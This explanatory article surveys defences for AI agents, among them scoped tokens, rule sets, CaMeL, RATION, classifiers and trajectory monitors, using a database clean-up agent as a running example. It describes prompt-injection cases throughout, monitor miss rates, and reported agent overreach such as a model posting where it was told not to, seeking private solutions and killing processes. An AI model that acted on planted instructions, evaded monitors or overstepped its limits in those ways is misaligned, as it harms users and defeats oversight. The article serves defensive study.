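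The type of action matters as well as its target. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as flagging an entry in it. The shop could let the agent mark copies for removal but not delete them.

### Credentials for one task

A narrow credential that never expires is still available to anyone who steals it, and to the agent in tasks that don't need it. OAuth Token Exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, set out in 2020, lets an agent swap the token it holds for another one made for a particular purpose. The new token can carry both identities or impersonate the user, in which case the receiving system sees only the user. With Rich Authorization Requests, the shop's token might contain:

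| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Acting for | The engineer who requested the clean-up |
| Agent | Clean-up agent |
| Action | Delete |
| Resource | test-copy-0412 |
| Expires | Two minutes after issue |

A thief could use this token only to delete one test copy, and only within two minutes. In the design Vuppala describes in Biometric Update, the receiving system also accepts each confirmed request only once. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

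Neither standard determines which permissions a user may pass on. If the shop's token service issued a token for any database the agent named, the agent could request one covering the live orders and delete them within seconds. Someone has to write a rule against such requests, and the database service has to enforce it. Vuppala also warns that if an agent can click its own approve button, the record of approval is worthless. For risky requests, he would require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a fingerprint.

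The standards are less complete when several agents are involved. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards supply building blocks but no consistent way to record that an agent is acting for a user. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a token can list earlier agents in a chain, but different companies' systems have no shared rules for checking the list. Both proposals are still drafts, so a service at the end of a long chain may not be able to verify who started it.

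### Permissions that shrink along the chain

When one agent passes work to another, the second should have no more power over that work than the first. If *A*₁ is the set of actions open to the first agent and *A*₂ the set normally open to the second, the second should have only the actions in both sets:

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂

Suppose the clean-up agent, which can delete only test copies, asks a maintenance agent, which can delete any database, to delete one. While it works on that request, the maintenance agent is limited to deleting test copies. This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which an agent with fewer permissions gets one with more to do something it isn't allowed to do itself.

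*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to memory, budgets and approvals. The second agent can see no more stored information than the first, has no larger budget, and still needs any human approval that the first one needed. An agent that delegates to several helpers has to divide its budget among them. If an agent with $400 to risk gave ten helpers a limit of $400 each, none of them would exceed the original limit, but together they could lose $4,000.

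In the team's own evaluation, its system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a rule, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. No agent lowered the security level by delegating work. But the system failed to intervene in about one violation in 19, so a rule that holds mathematically may still fail in the software that applies it.

### Isolated environments

Isolation removes an agent's routes to other systems, for example by running the agent on a machine with no network connection to the live database. It can therefore protect against actions that nobody thought to forbid. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) cites IsolateGPT, a design that runs each application separately and prompts the user before one application communicates with another and before irreversible actions.

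Most useful work requires some connection to the outside, because material has to get in and results have to get out. Any such connection may give an agent a way out, as the service that supplied software to OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in. The clean-up agent can't work in complete isolation, since its job is to change the shop's systems, but the shop could still block every connection except the one to the test databases.

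### A rule set for tool calls

A credential often can't express a condition such as "only databases whose names begin with test-copy". Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, does this with software placed between the agent and its tools. It checks each call against a list of rules. A rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the call's arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. An invented rule set for the clean-up agent could look like this:

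| Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Delete a database | The name is "orders-live" or ends in "-backup" |
| Allow | List databases | None |
| Allow | Read a database's details | None |
| Allow | Delete a database | The name begins with "test-copy-" |

The agent can delete "test-copy-0412" but not "orders-live". It can't delete "test-copy-orders-backup" either, because that name matches both a rule that allows deletion and a rule that forbids it, and the forbidding rule takes precedence. It can't send email, because no rule mentions email. The checks don't use a language model, so the same call always gets the same result.

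When Progent blocks a call, by default it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent finish its original task after an attack, but it could encourage an overeager agent to look for a way around the rule. Progent can instead end the run or ask the user, which seems wiser when the blocked call was a deletion.

Writing a new list of allowed calls for every request would take people too long, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new list allows any call that the old one does not. If it allows none, the new list takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval.

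In the team's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists as this week's tasks. The first rule list allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. Adding the tools for this task requires approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. To follow it, the agent would need a tool for sending email, which it can't get unless the approver agrees.

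### Requiring more confidence for riskier actions

A rule based on a database's name gives a clear yes or no, but whether an action fits the principal's purpose is often uncertain. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, deal with this through a delegation envelope, the set of actions an organisation authorises in advance. An action belongs in the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure and is within the agent's authority. When software can only estimate whether these four conditions hold, the action must meet a threshold:

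*P*(all four conditions hold) ≥ *α*(*R*)

Here *R* is the severity of the action, and *α* is the required probability, which never falls as severity rises.

The main example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must ask about international trips, visa risks and larger fare increases, and it can't rely on seat data more than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it can hold a fare and draft a message about the change, but buying a ticket is a separate step that can be left to a person.

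The shop could set *α* by comparing the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake. If a review costs *r* and a mistake costs *x*, letting the agent act alone is cheaper when its probability of being right is above 1 − *r*/*x*. With a $0.25 review, the threshold is 99.75% for a $100 test copy and 99.999875% for the live orders. By the 3/*n* rule, the shop would need a record of 2.4 million decisions, all correct, to justify the threshold for the live orders. An agent's stated confidence is nowhere near that accurate, so in practice the shop should always ask about the live orders or remove the permission altogether. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake.

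Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework and haven't tested it on agents. They do prove that if an organisation makes each of the four conditions stricter, the envelope can only shrink. The proof doesn't cover changes that add new tools or roles.

### Limits on accumulated actions

Steps that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, a company might let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both in the same transaction. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is within the rules, but the service never stays up long enough to be useful.

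RATION, which comes from the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, therefore keeps running totals. Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts three kinds of limit:

- the values an action may use, such as a single email recipient
- the size of one action, such as $200 per transfer
- the total over the task, such as three emails

Ordinary code then enforces these limits. RATION also uses records of similar tasks to list the tools an agent normally needs and to set normal levels for the number of calls, the number of changes and the amount of text the model processes. By default, it sets each level so that 95% of past runs stayed within it.

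Only some of these limits are firm. A call that breaks a limit from the user's request, or uses a tool that isn't on the list, never runs. If an agent exceeds a normal level, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the level by half, so a level of 4 changes would rise to 13.5 after three interventions. The shop can't base its ceiling on a number that rises whenever the agent exceeds it, and would have to state a total explicitly.

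Explicit totals made a large difference in tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Planted instructions redirected unprotected agents in 53.7% of attacked runs. Limits on single actions lowered this rate to 22.4%, and explicit totals lowered it further to 9.1%. The rate was 5.9% with the list of tools and 1.4% with the normal levels.

RATION also helped when nobody was attacking the agent. In one test, the user asked for a web page that didn't exist. Unprotected agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for instance by probing addresses the user hadn't mentioned. Progent reduced this to 58.3% and RATION to zero. The percentages are consistent with a dozen runs, so the exact figures mean little, but this is one of the few tests of such limits against overreach rather than attacks.

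### Separating instructions from data

A model protected by Progent or RATION can still read a planted instruction and try to follow it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents outside text from adding any new step to the agent's plan. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with two models that have different privileges. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

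1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and under what conditions.
2. A quarantined model reads outside text. It can return a value, such as a date or a summary, but can't call tools.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from. It can refuse a call if a security policy forbids using that value there.

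For the shop, the program might list the test copies, have the quarantined model read each description, and delete the copies that nobody has asked to keep. If an attacker wrote "email the customer list to this address" in a description, the program wouldn't do it, because it contains no step that sends email. But if the attacker wrote "nobody needs this copy", the program might delete that copy. Outside text can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. CaMeL's guarantee about the plan doesn't rule this out.

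The guarantee also fails when CaMeL agents pass work to each other. In one test, the team used three agents that were all running CaMeL correctly. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent read the database, where the team had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The second agent put the resulting summary in its message to the third, which handled notifications. The third agent's planning model treated that message as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

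In the team's successor system, multi-CaMeL, each message between agents has one part for the instruction and another for anything that came from a tool, which is sent as data. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any message that mixes the two.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Several of these defences have been tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases covering office work, banking, travel and Slack. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of successful attacks on this benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Only 6% of the changes to its rule lists needed approval.

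In that test, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's check didn't block any of them. The low rate must have come mainly from the model writing sensible rules. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. That is encouraging, but a busy user might review them only about as well as Anthropic's testers reviewed commands.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tools among several agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and none with multi-CaMeL. Their clearest measurement of lost performance came from a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a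 further 3.2 points on average. One of CaMeL's original developers took part in the study, so it is unlikely to exaggerate these losses.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the steps already in its program. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results, which the team had to add to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

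*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Du and colleagues found a much larger loss of performance when they ran rival defences on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

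| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 86.0% | 53.7% / 68.3% | 38.7% / 80.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 28.4% / 68.7% |
| Progent | 7.1% / 80.9% | 2.2% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 77.1% |
| RATION | 0.0% / 83.6% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 16.5% / 80.4% |

On AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked almost every attack, but the agent completed none of its tasks. With Progent, agents kept most of their usefulness on AgentDojo but hardly any on AgentDyn, where they have to change their plans in response to what they find.

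DTap, in which an automated attacker devises the attacks, was difficult for all three defences. One reason may be that some attacks alter tool descriptions, which CaMeL's planning model takes as trusted input. In the telecoms part of DTap, restoring the original descriptions reduced the success rate of attacks on RATION from 6.4% to zero.

RATION has the best combination of results in the table, but all of those results come from its developers. They also took its normal levels from other tasks in the same benchmarks, which probably resemble the test tasks more closely than a company's old records resemble its future work. When automated attackers tuned their text against RATION, their success rate on the telecoms tasks rose from 6.4% to between 12% and 16%.

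### Where limits fail

The invented rule set lets the agent delete "test-copy-0388" even if the nightly sales report reads from it. To prevent this, the shop could, for example, require engineers to give every copy an expiry date and allow the agent to delete a copy only after that date. The check would then depend on an engineer's decision instead of the agent's guess, although the agent couldn't delete any copy that lacked a date.

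Some attacks use only actions the agent is permitted to take. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not protect against an attack that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. The agent needs permission to buy any of them, so no limit on its tools can block a manipulated choice without also blocking an honest choice of the same product.

Permitted actions in separate tasks can also combine to cause harm. Suppose two test copies hold the same data. Deleting either one is harmless while the other remains, but the agent might delete one in Monday's task and the other in Tuesday's. RATION's totals cover a single task, so the shop would need a record that lasts from one task to the next and a rule against deleting the last copy.

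People who write rules can't foresee every need. If an engineer gives a database copy a name the rules don't allow, such as "tmp-0413", the clean-up agent can't delete it. Someone may then allow every name except that of the live database, which would expose any other important database the rule-writer forgot. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. If a model updates the rules instead, text planted in a tool's results may lead it to relax them.

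The enforcing software may also have flaws or gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of outside influence. Suppose a program marks a copy as safe to delete, then removes the mark if the copy's description contains a request to keep it. If an attacker has erased that request, the mark stays, and the interpreter may treat it as trusted even though it remains because of the attacker's change. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and has the same flaw. Users can add Progent without changing the agent's code, but it then can't check tools built into the agent.

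### The pressure to widen limits

Limits get in the way of work, and users remove many of them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule letting it run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

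Many of the rules restrict very little. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is in effect as broad as the first, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files and then run it. It isn't clear whether the percentages are of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything.

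Anthropic uses these figures to support its own classifier, but they come from users' recorded behavior rather than a survey. Switching prompts off can also be reasonable, for example on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value, and the figures don't show how often it was.

A limit lasts longer if the person it inconveniences can't remove it. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that take priority over the rules for a single task. At the shop, an engineer who is tired of approval prompts can switch them off in the agent's settings, but can't change the database service's permissions without asking the administrator who manages them. The administrator will face pressure too, but a request to give the agent access to the live orders should be easier to question than another approval prompt.

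### What a guarantee costs

If CaMeL lowered the clean-up agent's task completion rate by 13.4 percentage points, as it did for the two strongest models, 67 tasks a month would go back to an engineer. At ten minutes each and $60 an hour, that would cost $670 a month. With a credential that reaches only test copies, the shop's expected loss is at most about $150 a month, so CaMeL would cost more than it could save. CaMeL is also designed to protect against text written by strangers, and the agent reads little of that.

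The decision is harder for an agent that reads email from the public and can make payments. The two strongest models completed more tasks under CaMeL than weaker ones did, but they also needed it less. Without CaMeL, Fable 5 followed 1.5% of the 949 attacks on it, and GPT-5.5 followed none of its 949. Judging by these rates alone, a company might decide that CaMeL isn't worth the lost tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against that reading. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. Their data can't rule out a 0.4% success rate even against GPT-5.5. At that rate, someone who sent 500 malicious emails would have an 87% chance of getting at least one payment. With a suitable policy, CaMeL could block a payment to an address that came from an email, even if the attack is new.

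The AgentDyn results suggest that a general assistant, which has to respond to whatever it finds, would lose far more than 13.4 points under a fixed plan. Its owner could instead let it read and draft freely, and set a firm limit on the total for the few actions that spend money or can't be undone. With a limit of $200 per payment and $1,000 per month, an attacker with complete control of the assistant could still steal $1,000, but it could do the rest of its work without a fixed plan.

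## Checking, stopping and undoing actions while the agent runs

A limit of $200 per payment stops a payment of $300 but allows a payment of $150 to the wrong person. To catch the smaller payment, someone has to judge it individually, either before it goes out or soon enough afterwards to get the money back. Because people miss most dangerous commands when they have to approve every action, developers increasingly use another model to make these judgments.

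### A fast filter and a slower review

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would also start in auto mode.

Auto mode lets calls run without review if they can't change anything, such as file reads, or if they match a narrow rule the user has written. It ignores users' broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python command. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because version control normally keeps the old text. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

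The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described in March 2026. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations so they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier calls so text planted in a web page can't influence the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, leaving this material in made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction.

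The classifier first runs a fast filter, which outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter would block a call, the model rereads the same material and writes out its reasoning before it decides. This review is slower, but few calls need it.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends. The classifier also checks any instruction the agent gives to a sub-agent.

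For the clean-up agent, the classifier would receive the request to remove unused database copies, followed by a call to delete "test-copy-0412". It wouldn't receive the date of last use, because that came from the database service. It could therefore catch a deletion of the live orders, but it couldn't distinguish an unused copy from one that the nightly sales report uses. It might also block every deletion, because it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. The engineer could avoid this by naming the copies to delete in a message.

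OpenAI added a similar check to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it works. This reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, if the reviewer denies an action, Codex can either find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

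### Why most blocks are false alarms

Anthropic tested the classifier on real calls by its employees' agents, real cases of overreach, and artificial attempts to leak data:

| Version | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach let through (52 real cases) | Leaks let through (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

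The review removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many cases of overreach. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history.

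The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common dangerous calls are. If *π* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *FNR* the false-negative rate and *FPR* the false-positive rate, then

*P*(dangerous | blocked) = *π*(1 − *FNR*) / [*π*(1 − *FNR*) + (1 − *π*)*FPR*]

Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million calls, 100 are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless calls, or about 4,000, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. If 1 call in 100 were dangerous, 68% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct.

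If 1 in 10,000 of its calls were dangerous, the clean-up agent would make two dangerous calls a month. The classifier would miss one about every three months and block about 80 harmless calls a month. A false block usually leads only to a retry, so that many are tolerable. But an engineer who had to examine every block would see about fifty harmless calls for each dangerous one, and might start approving every blocked call.

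The base rate also matters for interpreting reports from customers. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, sessions of 26 harmless calls would produce the same figure.

If the shop could send everything the fast filter flags to an engineer, 2,000 changes a month would produce about 170 reviews, which would take 43 minutes at 15 seconds each. Only 6.6% of dangerous calls would get past the filter, although the engineer would still have to recognise the rest as dangerous. Deletions would probably trigger the filter more often than the average call, so the workload could be higher.

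### Harm in flagged sessions

Error rates on chosen cases don't show how much harm a check prevents in ordinary work. The best available evidence of that is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

The model that graded the sessions scored harm from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). A score of 7 or more counted as serious harm, but the gap between the modes appeared at every level Anthropic tested. The model also graded, on a separate scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

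These percentages cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Differences in how sessions were flagged could explain the whole gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which do serious harm. If the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions do serious harm, even though the modes are equally dangerous. The true gap could also be larger than the published one. Measuring it would require Anthropic to publish the share of all sessions in each mode that did serious harm.

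Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

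In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no planted instruction succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against those models without it. The test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

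### The test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 system administration requests, such as clearing out old branches or cancelling a job. Each request had a clear purpose but left some doubt about which targets the user meant, how many, or how risky the action was. The shop's request to remove unused copies is of the same kind.

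The agent took 253 state-changing actions, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of those 142 and let 115 through, a false-negative rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The agent often made such edits when the command-line tool it expected was missing.

The other 64 misses are more troubling because the classifier had examined those actions. It blocked 30% of the 91 dangerous actions it received and 32% of the 69 harmless ones, so on these requests it did no better than blocking at random.

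As Ji and colleagues also point out, their 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that had already seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so that only a fine point about what the user meant distinguished them. Their 81% also includes the file edits, without which the rate is 70.3%.

For a vague request like the shop's, 70% is probably the better guide, although Anthropic has changed the classifier since this April 2026 test. Vague requests also seem to cause much of the overreach. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents underspecified instructions based on 69 kinds of real incident or known tool behaviour. All five combinations of agent and model overstepped far more often than they completed the task safely.

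*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented auto mode with calls that the 97 AgentDojo tasks didn't need, weighted by harm. A reversible read had a weight of 1, and an irreversible action affecting money or other people had a weight of 27. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total. Four other defences, including Progent and CaMeL, allowed between 8% and 13%.

However, auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the calls that a task entitled the agent to make, while the others refused between 5% and 40% of the same calls. Auto mode interferes less with legitimate work but leaves more unnecessary access open. The comparison isn't exact, because the team could score auto mode only on calls that its agent issued. When the team put the request for a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed the call every time. That fits Anthropic's design, which treats the user's words as the source of permission.

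### Judging the whole trajectory

Checking each call separately can let through a sequence that nobody would approve as a whole. The clean-up agent might save storage by shortening how long the database service keeps deleted databases. Thirty calls later, it might delete a copy. Each action is reasonable for a clean-up agent, but together they could make a mistaken deletion permanent.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in the company's own use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model followed a public benchmark's instructions to post on GitHub. In another, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps that each look acceptable can lead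 to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it grows, for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs.

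OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gave no percentages. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but one of its examples makes that judgement questionable. In that example, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which did no harm only because it timed out.

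OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that statement covers only this deployment. OpenAI published it on 20 July 2026, the same day it found that agents in its security tests had probably attacked Hugging Face.

A trajectory monitor reads much more than a classifier of single calls. If it reread the whole run after each of the clean-up agent's 40 calls, it would process 820 calls instead of 40. For a run of 1,350 calls, it would process about 912,000. Servers can reuse some of the work, but a developer will still be tempted to run the monitor less often. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor at OpenAI that reviewed sessions after they had ended. Such a monitor can find a pattern of misbehaviour, but it can't stop the run in which the pattern appears.

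### Predicting an unsafe state

A monitor could also step in before the agent does anything wrong, if it could estimate where the run was heading. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, do this with a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from one to another. The method has four steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the agent has checked who uses a database. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
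2. The developers run the agent many times and count how often it moves from each state to each other state.
3. Software calculates the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state from every other state.
4. During a real run, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if that chance is above a threshold.

If the agent was in state *i* a total of *nᵢ* times and moved from there to state *j* on *nᵢⱼ* of them, the estimated probability of that move is

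*P*(*i* → *j*) = (*nᵢⱼ* + 1)/(*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*)

where *kᵢ* is the number of moves possible from state *i*. The added 1 prevents a possible move from having a probability of zero just because it never happened in the test runs. The risk *h* in each state then follows from the risks in the states that can come next:

*h*(*i*) = Σⱼ *P*(*i* → *j*) × *h*(*j*)

An unsafe state has a risk of 1, and a safe ending has a risk of 0.

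Suppose the clean-up agent prepares to delete a database without checking whether it is in use in 5% of tasks, and 20% of those deletions would hit the live database. If the agent never deletes the live database after checking, the risk at the start of a task is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. Once the agent has skipped the check, the risk is 20%. A monitor that intervenes when the risk exceeds 10% would not act at the start of any task, but would later intervene in 25 of the month's 500 tasks. It would prevent five deletions of the live database and raise 20 false alarms.

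Wang and colleagues tested the method on an agent doing simulated household tasks, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider.

| Response | Intervenes when risk exceeds | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
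| Warn | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent when the risk reached 10% prevented most harm but also most work. Warning it instead gave a better balance, but the agent might ignore warnings, so relying on them would be risky where a single failure could be disastrous.

In driving simulations, the monitor predicted a collision up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but at that setting it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the setting without false alarms, its average warning ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to 0.01 seconds in another, which is too short to respond. The driving software wasn't a language model, so these results show only that the method can work on different kinds of system.

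The monitor is fast. With the risks calculated in advance, each check took less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states, while the clean-up agent makes a call only every 2 seconds. Checks in the driving tests took about 100 milliseconds.

It is harder to make sure the chain describes the agent correctly. In the chain, the next move depends only on the current state. If the states don't record whether the agent has read a stranger's text, for example, the chain will give the same risk to a run with a planted instruction as to one without. Recording more facts in the states helps, but each one can double the number of states.

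Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs per scenario. If the clean-up agent skips its check in 5% of tasks, there is a 21% chance that 30 runs would include no skipped check. The formal guarantee for household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and it would still allow an error of 10 percentage points, so the chain could estimate a true risk of 1% as 11%. The shop could use such a chain to find the steps where risk rises sharply, but not to decide whether the risk to its live orders is acceptable.

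### How far the agent gets before it stops

Unless the agent waits for each decision, it keeps working while the monitor detects a problem and the stop takes effect. If this takes *d* seconds and the agent makes *r* calls per second, it makes *r* × *d* more calls. With a 60-second delay, the clean-up agent makes 30 more calls, of which 3 on average change state.

| Delay | Further calls | Further changes, on average |
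|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60 seconds | 30 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 30 |

For the longer delays, we assume that the agent goes straight on to other tasks. If each change can cost at most $100, the average loss from a 60-second delay is at most about $300. But the agent could make all four deletions in less than 10 seconds.

An agent can keep acting after the decision to stop it. If the database service checks only a token's expiry time, a cancelled two-minute token still works until it expires, and the agent could make up to 60 more calls. Ending the agent's program may not stop a script it has already started. A reliable stop therefore has to block access at the database service.

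If the agent waits for each check, no call runs unchecked, but the work takes longer. A three-second check on all 40 calls adds two minutes to an 80-second task. Checking only the four calls that make changes adds 12 seconds. For a job like this, the shop could check changes before they run and leave the reads to a slower monitor.

Stopping can also cause harm. If the agent has switched off the sales report to connect it to another database, stopping the agent at that moment leaves the report off. Whoever stops an agent needs a record of what it has changed and a way to finish or reverse the work.

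### Undoing what the agent did

With delayed deletion, a database disappears from view at once, but the service erases it only after a waiting period. This works if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the agent deletes a copy that the finance team opens every 60 days. With the 48-hour period that Railway now applies to every deletion, the team has about a 3% chance of looking for the copy before it is erased. A 30-day period raises the chance to 50%, and a 60-day period raises it to almost 100%. The agent must not have permission to shorten the period.

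A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. Restoring one removes good changes along with bad ones. If the shop takes a snapshot every six hours and receives ten orders an hour, restoring the latest one loses up to 60 orders, or 30 on average, so the shop may prefer to copy back only the damaged part. The shop must also keep its snapshots where the agent can't delete them.

In a staged commit, the agent's changes go into a temporary copy and become permanent only after a check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a system called Caper. Before each shell command, Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox. It runs the command in the sandbox without network access and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

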